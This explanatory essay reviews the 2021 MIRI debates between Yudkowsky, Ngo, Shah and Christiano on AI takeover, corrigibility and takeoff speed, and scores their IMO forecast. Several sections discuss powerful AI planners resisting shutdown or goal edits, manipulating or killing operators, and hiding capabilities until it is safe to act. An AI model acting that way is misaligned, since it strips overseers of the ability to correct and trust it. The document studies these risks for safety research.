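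That request is a problem for anyone looking for a crux. If Yudkowsky explained an idea at length only because Ngo doubted it, refuting the idea might not change his forecast. Shah later asked Yudkowsky whether the argument was one of several independent reasons to expect doom, so that refuting it would make almost no difference, or whether refuting it would change his overall view.

Yudkowsky had more trouble summarising Ngo's position than Ngo had summarising his. When Ngo asked him to try, Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure he could do it without producing a straw man. At a later session, Soares suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, though Ngo had not said that anyone should feel helpless.

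### Why Yudkowsky thought someone must act

Yudkowsky's argument to Ngo had three premises. Someone must use an early AGI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. Any act that could do this requires a powerful search over possible futures. A search that powerful will, by default, resist correction by its builders.

He began with what happens after the first AGI. In his best case, only a few groups would have the technology for between three months and two years. They could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level, but the knowledge would spread, and someone would eventually scale it that far. Survival would therefore depend on one of the early groups using its AGI for a *pivotal act*, his term for an action that prevents any later AI system from destroying the world. He assumed that humans could not perform such an act without AGI, because otherwise they could do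 it now.

His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the chips developers use to train AI. He used this example, which he did not plan to carry out, as a stand-in for a different act that he preferred not to name. He meant it to show roughly how much power the act would take and how far outside acceptable politics it would be.

Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which AI systems make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was among the most dangerous jobs anyone could give an AI, since it would involve writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him. He also proposed monitoring AI projects closely enough that the United States and China could work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Another of his suggestions was that an AI might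 produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders restrict development. Yudkowsky replied that governments have not historically cooperated that well, and that an AI able to persuade world leaders on demand would be a superhuman manipulator.

Ngo thought that arguing in terms of a pivotal act meant assuming doom from the start. He agreed to do so anyway, partly because he felt he had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics.

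Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject of governments on 14 September. Ngo asked how governments might react after AI had packed a century of change into a decade and made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a decade. He thought the most cooperation anyone could hope for was what the United States and the Soviet Union had managed in avoiding nuclear war. He also thought it more likely than not that a government such as the American or British one would prepare for AGI no better than it had for pandemics before 2020.

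Ngo answered that one could also conclude from Covid-19 that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous expense to avoid a small risk, and he asked who had predicted such severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not, but he called the optimistic lesson absurd because American regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own working tests. Ngo said he was not predicting the optimistic outcome and only wanted to show that Yudkowsky was selecting the pessimistic lesson. The pandemic was a single event compatible with both readings, so it was weak evidence for either.

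Soares suspected that the real disagreement was over how long the world would have AI systems that are very useful but too weak to take over. Ngo hoped this period would be long, giving researchers time to practise alignment and governments time to see what was coming. Yudkowsky expected it to last less than five years. He thought no single principle ruled out a longer period, but several things would have to go differently from how he expected.

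To show where he thought the danger began, Yudkowsky described the task of getting an AI to produce two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, and put them on a plate. He expected the first system able to do this would also be able to end the world. Ngo thought this threshold was reasonable. At the end of the session, he said the disagreement seemed to depend to a surprising extent on takeoff speed.

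### Why a useful plan might be dangerous

Ngo replied that developers could build an AI that understands the world very well but does not pursue goals in it. His example was a system trained only to prove mathematical theorems, which might become far better at this than any human without having any goals outside mathematics.

Yudkowsky compared this to building a machine that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. It's possible in principle, but the two skills have so much in common that training for one will produce the other unless someone takes special care to prevent it. He thought that proving theorems, designing machines and outwitting people also overlap, and that people who don't know what these skills have in common will underestimate how much. Humans evolved under selection for things like chipping handaxes and scheming against one another, and the same brains later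 built nuclear reactors.

In his view, they have *consequentialism* in common. Yudkowsky used the word for a process that searches over possible futures and outputs the plans that score highest, not for the ethical theory that the rightness of an action depends on its results. The process does not have to be conscious, or even a mind. He asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. If that output also kills the machine's operators, the machine will still produce it, even though no hostility is involved.

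Ngo objected that humans are a poor guide to AI because they evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power. Human genes also carry so little knowledge that each person has to relearn almost everything, which favoured general learning ability. Developers, he said, need not train AI that way. He also pointed to GPT-3, which could do many reasoning tasks but lost track of what it was doing when it ran for long. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was a special case, a vast collection of shallow memorised patterns, and he doubted that enlarging such models would be enough to reach AGI. Developers later trained language models to carry out long tasks, so the incoherence Ngo cited was not a lasting limit, and the same family of models has gone much further than Yudkowsky expected.

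The two came closest to agreeing about theorem proving. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-checkable proof of one hard theorem would save the world, there would be a plausible route to safety, using a system that combined many shallow patterns with a great deal of search. He would switch to that research at once, but he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. Science would be more dangerous because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means searching for set-ups that will have particular consequences.

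Ngo then described a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Someone gives it a scenario and a goal, and it writes a plan without carrying it out. He thought such a system would reason about consequences without trying to bring them about. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was coherent and that the planner might be somewhat safer. But he argued that it would become dangerous, with no internal change, if its user entered the actual state of the world as the scenario. He also argued that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be too complicated for the people following it to check.

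Ngo asked whether training could at least get such a planner to spend 99 percent of its effort on the problem and only 1 percent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill its operators. To be safe, he said, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished working out how.

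Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this kind of reasoning comes in degrees. Ngo thought a system could have a little of it, depending on its training. It might run experiments for a few hours and then lose track of what it was doing, because it had not been trained to remember things for a month. Yudkowsky replied that the important question is which mental machinery a task needs at all, since making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been nearly as hard as making a hundred million. He also argued that limits set in training might not hold, recalling a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, but could handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising, and Yudkowsky said a hundredfold increase would not surprise him either.

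### Soares's laser

The third premise concerns *corrigibility*, Yudkowsky's term for whatever would keep a wrongly built AI from resisting when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Ngo thought obedience was as natural a goal for a mind as making paperclips. If developers rewarded obedience across a large amount of training data, he expected it to become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought obedience of that strength would be a good start.

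Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had rewarded humans only for spreading their genes and had produced creatures that want other things. Ngo pointed out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them aim at it. An AI trained on human text would have a concept of obedience, he argued, which weakens the comparison. Yudkowsky conceded that training differs from evolution but expected the same trouble. An AI rewarded for obedience might learn to want something else, such as high ratings from people, just as Cottier's maze program learned to look for red doors.

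After the second session, Soares wrote out what he thought Yudkowsky had been trying to get across, which was that saving the world would take a long series of clever actions that forces history down a narrow path. The steps of such a plan have to push the same way, like the light waves in a laser, and not undo each other. If one step trades five oranges for two apples and the next trades the two apples for four oranges, the two steps together lose an orange.

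To hit a distant target, the plan must also cope with obstacles. Soares compared these obstacles to fog that scatters the beam and mirrors that send it elsewhere, so the plan needs ways to refocus and redirect itself. In this analogy, shutting the AI down scatters the beam and editing its goals puts a mirror in the way, but the people who do these things want a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except theirs.

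Yudkowsky called it a good analogy and thought it showed why corrigibility goes against the nature of a powerful planner, though people might assume the two are unrelated. He also cited MIRI's own failure to solve the problem. At one workshop, a roomful of people spent days trying to describe a system that would let its makers shut it down without also manipulating them into doing so, and someone found a flaw in every proposal.

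Yudkowsky said he was claiming only that the problem is difficult, and this supports that claim. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, someone could build a superintelligence that sincerely believes 2 + 2 = 5. But a few failed workshops are weak evidence about what a larger field could find. The analogy also assumes that the target is fixed before anyone tries to correct it. A planner that aimed to do what its makers would approve of might have no reason to treat their corrections as fog.

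Soares guessed that Ngo understood the argument, might even accept it, and believed the world could get by without lasers. If so, the crux was whether AI systems built from many shallow patterns could do enough to end the danger. Soares doubted they could and spent almost none of his effort on aligning such systems. He asked whether the reverse was true of Ngo, though he suspected Ngo would want to change the wording.

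### Ngo's own case

In the early sessions Ngo mostly asked questions, so it was often hard to tell what he believed. He set out his own view on 25 September. According to MIRI's summary, he expected narrow AI systems to outperform people in many kinds of scientific research. He was also hopeful about training agents on bounded tasks and rewarding them, probably through human feedback, for doing each one well.

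Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, reconstructs the rest of Ngo's argument. Ngo thought catastrophe would come from agents trained on open-ended goals in rich environments. These would be much harder to build, because feedback from the real world is slow and realistic artificial environments are difficult to make. Meanwhile, increasingly capable narrow systems would misbehave in ways that governments could not ignore. The United States and China could then stop other countries from taking the lead in AI, which Ngo thought would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons. The note-taker reread the document several times to find this argument and was still unsure of having understood it.

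The case depends on narrow systems becoming useful, and failing visibly, well before anyone builds dangerous ones. Yudkowsky had already objected to this at the first session, asking what anyone could do with a system weak enough to be safe that would stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. He said he could build Ngo a very safe rock if Ngo could save the world with one. At their last meeting, on 4 October, the two were still discussing shallow thinking, deep generality and what a pivotal act would require.

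### Shah on what carries over from training

In November, Shah summarized the argument for his alignment research newsletter and sent the summary to both men to check, which led to a conversation with Yudkowsky. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* is easier to follow than the earlier conversations because Shah accepted much more of Yudkowsky's argument at the outset. He agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, that people will build systems that produce such plans, and that this is a major reason to worry.

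He gave three reasons for being more optimistic anyway. Partial measures, such as having an AI state plans without carrying them out, might raise the level of intelligence at which things go fatally wrong, perhaps far enough for people to reach safety first. A planning AI might end up with a good enough goal without much special effort. He also expected people to coordinate somewhat to avoid the riskiest projects.

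Yudkowsky asked for specifics because he thought optimists relied on vague phrases such as "an AI that helps with alignment". He said they picture it designing nanomachines when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah said he had the same trouble with stories of doom, which were vague about how the AI became so badly misaligned, but he offered some examples of how AI could help. An AI assistant could inspect another network and label its internal parts in terms people understand. It could also rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make the network behave badly, which developers could then use in training.

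Yudkowsky had thought of similar projects and wanted someone to try them. He didn't think they would be enough, because better tools for looking inside a network might only provide stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, not a way to stop it. Shah said projects like these were the kind of help he had in mind, and concluded that this was not the crux after all. He thought they differed over how hard it is to align large neural networks. Soares was not convinced. He wanted Shah first to state, in terms Yudkowsky would accept, which problems the better tools would leave unsolved.

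They then considered training an AI in settings where it is too weak to do harm, such as replying to messages, and having people rate its answers. What it learned would later have to carry over to settings where mistakes could be fatal. Shah thought it might or might not. Yudkowsky was confident that the method would fail in a particular way, and expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

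He expected the skill to carry over because the same methods of finding effective plans work everywhere, just as humans who evolved on the savannah could work out how to survive in space. He saw no similar reason for good behaviour to carry over. Nor, he thought, could anyone train it directly in the dangerous settings, because the first bad answer there would kill the people rating the answers. He also believed that deference conflicts with what makes a planner powerful.

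Shah used the car example against Yudkowsky, who would never accept that training a robot only on blue cars guarantees that it will drive red ones badly. So Yudkowsky could not conclude that the right values would fail to carry over merely because training differs from use. He needed a separate reason why values carry over less well than skills. His reason was the argument about lasers, which Shah thought treated corrigibility as a restraint added to a system that already had some other goal.

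Shah offered *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) as a counterexample. In this design, the AI does not know its goal at first and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. While uncertain, it would ask useful questions and avoid irreversible actions as part of pursuing its goal. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends entirely on the assumptions the AI uses to interpret human behaviour. If they are right, it will learn what people want and have no need to be corrigible, but if they are slightly wrong, it will learn the wrong thing, become certain of it and stop accepting correction. Shah agreed that such a system would not let people shut it down once it had learned enough.

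By the next day he had worked out that they wanted corrigibility for different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted it so that people could survive getting the goal wrong, while Shah wanted it as a way to get the goal right gradually. Shah accepted that CIRL did nothing for the first purpose, but he thought it showed that the second was compatible with powerful planning. Ngo disagreed, pointing out that the same description fits AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, which sends out scouts to learn more about how to win. Calling CIRL's target "goodness" proves nothing if nobody knows how to make CIRL learn goodness.

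In their exchange, Shah and Yudkowsky found an ambiguity and narrowed the question. Both expected powerful planners, and Shah claimed only that disaster was not overwhelmingly likely, not that the planners would be safe. In a chatroom conversation published in January 2023, Yudkowsky and the writer Scott Alexander discussed how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

### The dispute over abstractions

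Ngo and Yudkowsky never narrowed their disagreement as far, because they kept returning to how much anyone should trust a general theory. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was repeating a mistake from his 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky had relied heavily on the idea of an AI improving itself, and AI then advanced rapidly without it. Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and he expected the same of consequentialism.

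Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed something but drew a different lesson. He still believed his claims about self-improvement, which concerned what happens once an AI is already very capable. Developers had made progress earlier by a duller route, using far more computing power. He compared himself to someone who worries about how an app will handle a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire programmers. That person's theory about handling many users is sound but is about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that a forecast also has to assume that nothing else will make the theory irrelevant first. A correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect once it relies on that assumption. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should state the assumption explicitly.

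Ngo then asked what expected utility theory, the theory behind consequentialism, had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that weighs each outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and act accordingly. He added that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. Ngo objected that everyone knew these things already. He argued that people who admire an elegant theory tend to overestimate how well it fits old data, and that advance predictions are science's best protection against this mistake.

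Yudkowsky compared the demand to rejecting evolutionary psychology because everybody already knew that people enjoy sex. The theory still explains why they do, when they could have loved rolling down hills instead. He thought that with only two examples of general intelligence to study, natural selection and humans, people had to either reason from what they had already seen or rely on some other theory without admitting it.

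In a later written exchange, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was judging two kinds of idea by one standard. Newton's theory of gravity makes claims about the planets, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, and the sensible question is whether it applies to the case at hand. Ngo replied that he could not yet address that question, because he was unsure Yudkowsky's abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. He could not yet tell it apart from the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which seems able to explain any event afterwards. A full explanation would have satisfied him, and he had asked for predictions only because Yudkowsky found one so hard to give.

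Yudkowsky himself said he thought people would learn to see consequentialism only by working through many examples, like homework exercises, and that he didn't know which exercises to set. A deep idea may be this hard to teach, but a confused one would be too, and Ngo had no way to tell from the conversation which this was. Soares suggested that the two had found a "meta-crux" about which conclusions a person may draw from which observations. Yudkowsky and Ngo then agreed to move on.

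At the end of that session Ngo said he understood the outline of Yudkowsky's views much better but had not yet changed his mind much. He expected to shift somewhat after thinking about them, though probably not most of the way. In the March 2022 question session he said he did not find Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence too implausible, but thought they could not support such strong conclusions. He said the two of them had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, that these attitudes were hard even to pin down, and that further debate would probably run into the same difference. He thought it would be more productive for someone to inhabit Yudkowsky's view deeply enough to rederive its conclusions, and then find new explanations that led to clearer cruxes.

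### One detailed future or many

The question session also brought out a dispute over how to imagine the future. One participant wondered why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a *mainline*, a single detailed future that he considered most likely, while his opponents often said things that were merely "not absurd" and did not seem to describe any one world.

Christiano replied that he had a complete picture too, but that it was a broad spread of possible worlds, so he answered most questions with probabilities. He thought a mainline was seldom a good way to describe uncertainty, and he distrusted neat stories that fit everything, since people usually produce them in hindsight. He suspected that Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future, but attributed more of the contrast between them to different communication styles. Another participant did not see why anyone would treat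 talking about a mainline as an ideal, since it seemed to require one future specific enough to answer many unrelated questions, with each answer more likely than not.

A defender of Yudkowsky's approach said that considering several futures was fine, but that most people handle a large number of them by thinking about their features separately, and can then lose track of which features are compatible. Someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd would have to produce one such number, and showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd would not help. Likewise, an optimist who expects AI to be powerful enough to end the danger and limited enough to be safe should describe at least one world in which the same system is both.

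In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky went further and claimed that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms will be less hopeful than a forecast that freely combines the features people would like. Shah did not understand why that would be true of every reasonable story. Requiring consistency rules out some carelessly imagined disasters as well as some carelessly imagined happy futures. A story of doom also has to combine a training method, a goal that went wrong and developers who failed to stop it, and Shah had found few stories that specified the first two.

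## The 2021 debate on takeoff speed and the search for a bet

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, shared Yudkowsky's fear that AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagreed about how much would happen before then. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced their dispute as a sequel to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky saw it that way too, and said Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* could have come from Hanson's side.

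The essay defined takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano put the actual rate at 3 or 4 percent, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5 percent until an AI killed everyone almost at once.

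They also disagreed about how close existing technology was to AGI. As MIRI summarised the two positions, Christiano thought that systems like GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology, and that developers only needed to scale them up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably take people by surprise.

### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

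Christiano argued that if some sum of money buys an AI that can take over the world, then half that sum, spent six months earlier, should buy a less powerful one that still transforms the world. Its owner would make enormous profits for six months. Christiano expected somebody to pursue those profits, so he expected very powerful AI to arrive before unstoppable AI.

He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Suppose human researchers double the output of AI systems every year, while the systems gradually get better at doing the research. The systems should overtake the humans when they can double their own output in about a year. Christiano asked why anyone would expect this to happen only once they could double their abilities in ten seconds. In a simple version of the model, where AI can fully replace human researchers, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that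 three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the total time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so even on this account, runaway progress comes within a year of AI overtaking the humans. The takeoff is gradual because of the years before that point, when Christiano expected AI to earn perhaps trillions of dollars and companies to bid up the price of everything that goes into making chips.

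He also argued from the history of technology that big jumps happen mostly in fields where few people are working, and that the results usually need years of improvement before they matter much. As a field attracts money, its researchers use up the easy gains, and progress becomes the sum of many small improvements. He thought deep learning was already becoming this kind of industry.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden one

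Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before the dangerous one, but he denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the machinery in human brains but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. He argued that an AI's strategy could change just as abruptly. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of it, and then act.

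He also thought the economy would not adopt most of what weaker AI could offer. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from bureaucracy. A car that drives itself well in 99 percent of situations is almost worthless on existing roads. If AI learned to build houses, he expected that using it to do so would be illegal. World output could therefore stay on trend until an AI could act without anyone's permission.

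Christiano replied that housing and healthcare were beside the point, because he expected the early growth in factories, solar panels, robots, chips and data centres. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed and pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its AI chips. Carl Shulman, another researcher, went through industries one by one and found room for automation that regulators would not heavily block. Yudkowsky conceded that if chip production could absorb much better AI with no other bottleneck, it would play a larger part in a takeoff than he usually imagined.

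His other objection was that Christiano assumed investors would know what to fund. Billions of dollars might go into AI while AGI came from a slightly different approach, on which one team could spend a billion before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He thought many important inventions had come about this way, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which accounted for a tiny part of all spending on machines for travel.

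Rob Bensinger of MIRI did not see how the modest impact of most past innovations could bear on whether there is a reachable algorithm that reasons about science as well as a person without needing vast computing power. This history is still some evidence, since engineers in many fields have looked for such shortcuts and seldom found them, but its weight depends on the assumption that intelligence resembles the things those engineers were building.

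### Go, the atomic bomb and the brain

They spent longest on a few examples, the first of which was the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky did not remember anyone in the field saying a year earlier that this was about to happen. Christiano tried to measure how surprising the progress was. Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind rated its later program AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, so it came about eleven years early. Christiano had first guessed five or six years early. He deducted something from the eleven for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, and settled on about ten.

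He acknowledged that the jump was larger than he had thought, but it did not change his conclusion. Go had been a neglected field in which a single programmer could set the record until a well-funded laboratory arrived. He did not expect a similar jump in a field where companies had already spent trillions. Yudkowsky replied that there had been plenty of investment in "better software" before AlphaGo, but none of it had gone into building that particular system.

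Christiano said that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and nearly everything else, while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Even the bomb seemed to Christiano less abrupt than what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, in a country that accounted for about a third of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky answered that he worried more about AGI than about nuclear weapons because he expected AGI to be different.

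The discussion of brains came closer to a crux. Cotra asked Yudkowsky what would change if he believed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the size of their brains, rather than in how those brains work. He said that would be a pretty different world and would affect his views on takeoff. He argued against the idea by pointing out that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He also argued that if a bigger brain were enough for human intelligence, evolution should have produced it long ago, since large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than our ancestors could.

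Christiano thought brain size was the main difference. He replied that elephants need large brains to run large bodies. Birds are clever with small brains, so evolution plainly does not give every animal as good a brain as it could support. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman added that intelligence may do little for an animal with few ways to use it. The correlation between a person's IQ and their success at work is said to be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but nearer 0.2 for simple manual labour. If the correlation is only 0.1 for an elephant or an orca, a better brain would help the animal little.

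The candidate crux then failed to separate their views. Yudkowsky had been defending the claim that our ancestors' brains worked better than those of dinosaurs, which Christiano did not dispute. Yudkowsky was less committed to a great change between chimpanzees and humans, and he asked whether Christiano could accept 27 important innovations in that last period and 243 earlier ones. Christiano said yes, though he later called 27 implausible, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was again confused about the cruxes.

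Cotra asked a better question: how long would an AI need to improve itself to overwhelming power with no help from people? For a weak system the answer is "never". She suggested that Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to some fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and then shrink, perhaps by half each year. In Christiano's version, there would be years when an AI could in principle take off alone but nobody would let it try, because people working with AI would be faster. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement, and it looks like a double crux. Both men agreed that the answer for GPT-3 was still "never", so in 2021 neither could check what would happen once the answer changed.

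### Why they could not find a bet

Yudkowsky kept saying that people who reasoned like Christiano would be caught off guard, as he thought they had been by AlphaGo and GPT-3. This annoyed Christiano, who argued that if his way of thinking had a bad record, Yudkowsky should be able to name something it would get wrong next. Christiano offered to bet on test scores, wages, robotics, income from AI products or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose.

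Yudkowsky said he did not know much about the years before the end of the world. His theory was about what happens once an AI crosses some threshold of generality, and for ordinary questions he would extend the trend or ask a good forecaster, as Christiano did. This made betting nearly useless, because if two people both give a 90 percent chance that a test score stays on trend, the result can't show an observer which of them to trust. Cotra objected that someone who expected the world to end so much sooner than the forecasters did ought to disagree with them about something before then. Yudkowsky replied that he expected surprises but could not say which trends would break. Cotra and Christiano suggested betting on how many trends in a collection would break, but the three never agreed on a collection.

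Several other attempts to find a bet failed for different reasons. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano proposed testing this by how long AI took to go from the level of an average high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he too expected this to take years, not decades. They also considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which Christiano imagined starting below $10 million a year and doubling annually. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two should surprise him. Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted it, but he could win that bet only after a catastrophe had occurred.

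Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a bet about architecture. Yudkowsky doubted that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough, as he had in his discussion with Ngo, while Christiano thought it might be, with routine adjustments. Christiano listed five possible changes to the design and asked which ones counted as large, and the answers implied that large changes were already happening more than once a year. Yudkowsky would not say which innovations he thought mattered, because he did not want anyone to build them.

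Misunderstanding was another obstacle. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not pass an ideological Turing test on one section of Christiano's essay. He later named three things he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano accepted only the doubling. He did not expect many such programmers, and he thought $10 trillion models would come only after people had faced the danger.

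### The forecast on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano found one question to bet on, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is an annual contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. A group of researchers had already made this a Grand Challenge for AI. Someone told Yudkowsky that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave it about an 8 percent chance of happening by 2025. He doubled the figure and said "at least 16%", but did not claim to know whether Christiano would go lower.

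Christiano's estimate was lower. He started below 4 percent, then raised it after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He posted the final terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the Grand Challenge's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. That usually meant problem 6, but the terms switched to problem 3 in years when problem 6 was of a kind that machines might find easy. He treated Yudkowsky's figure for gold as exactly 16 percent. The bet was for credit as a forecaster, with no money at stake.

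Yudkowsky's one reservation was that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest. He did not want to lose because of that requirement if the technical capability existed. He spoke of the end of 2025, while Christiano's forecast was about the contests. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, Christiano called this difference the largest point of confusion and hoped the two of them would settle any dispute. Under its rules, the market would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

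In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a result at silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. Christiano had said that silver would earn Yudkowsky nothing. The system solved problem 6, but 2024 was one of the years when the rule used problem 3 instead, which the system did not solve.

A year later, on 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Three former medallists had graded its answers. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, graded by the contest's own coordinators. Neither company had released its system as open source, so nobody had won the Grand Challenge on its full terms. Some readers hesitated after OpenAI's announcement, but a later comment under Christiano's post reported that the Manifold market had resolved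 to yes and that he had confirmed it. Christiano had given gold an 8 percent chance. He had given 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which did not happen, since both systems failed on problem 6, which counted as the hardest that year.

### What the result is worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16 percent and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. A reader who had given the two views equal odds should now give Yudkowsky's view 67 percent, and one who had given it 20 percent should now give it 33 percent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the reader who started with equal odds would have moved only to 52 percent for Christiano's view.

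That calculation is valid only if the two forecasts followed from the two theories, and they hardly did. Yudkowsky had doubled a number from a website, and Christiano had thought for a few hours about a field he had never worked in. Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, then agreed with a critic that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. The critic had suggested a ratio nearer 1.05, which would move a reader who started at 50 percent to about 51. Yudkowsky also still thought gold was unlikely, so plenty of people who rejected his theory of takeoff could have beaten him on this question. One commenter said 30 percent, and Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16.

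Christiano doubted that the bet on theorem proving tested the deeper dispute. Few companies had invested in the field, so a jump there would not contradict his view about crowded fields. There was also hardly any past trend to extrapolate, and the results had little economic value. He said that other questions did involve crowded fields, clear trends and economic value, but that he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed.

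Still, he had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. In odds, this is a move from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not. His reason was that success would show that progress depended on engineering effort, whereas he had expected it to come slowly and smoothly from larger models. He added that he would move in the same direction but less far if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

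The scores do not look like a sudden jump. An AI reached silver in 2024 and gold in 2025, though the systems worked differently and the 2024 one took up to three days on some problems. Christiano was wrong about when AI would get this good at mathematics, but that does not show that it skipped the intermediate stages. On takeoff speed, a small update towards Yudkowsky seems about right, and 67 percent is too much.

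### What would count as evidence now

Near the end of their September conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed which future events would favour each of their views. These remarks were less precise than a bet, but some were closer to the real disagreement. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on particular AGI projects would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Although this is only a plan, and the data centres would serve ordinary customers as well as research, it counts slightly against Yudkowsky's view by his own standard.

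Income from programming tools is harder to score. In Christiano's rough sketch, Codex would still have been earning less than $100 million a year in 2025. Anthropic reported that its programming tool, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion by November 2025, six months after general release. The comparison is loose because Claude Code is a later product from another company. Revenue grew much faster than in Christiano's sketch, and in one of the lightly regulated industries where Yudkowsky had said he would look for a big jump. But AI was also earning a great deal of money before any takeoff, as Christiano had predicted.

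Christiano named some signs that would favour Yudkowsky's view, including AI that looked very capable but added little value, and a new design that improved performance as much as making the model ten times larger. He and Cotra both wanted to watch for breaks in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. A graph of scores over time is less useful, because a steady line may only mean that companies kept spending more.

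Yudkowsky distrusted such graphs for another reason. He said that after any surprise, somebody can find a measure on which it was on trend. Christiano's answer was to write the forecast down first. Even then, a steady trend in capabilities is weak evidence about their main disagreement, because Yudkowsky expected many trends to hold until the threshold. The more relevant measurement would be how fast AI systems can improve AI without people, compared with how fast people and AI can do it together.

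## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

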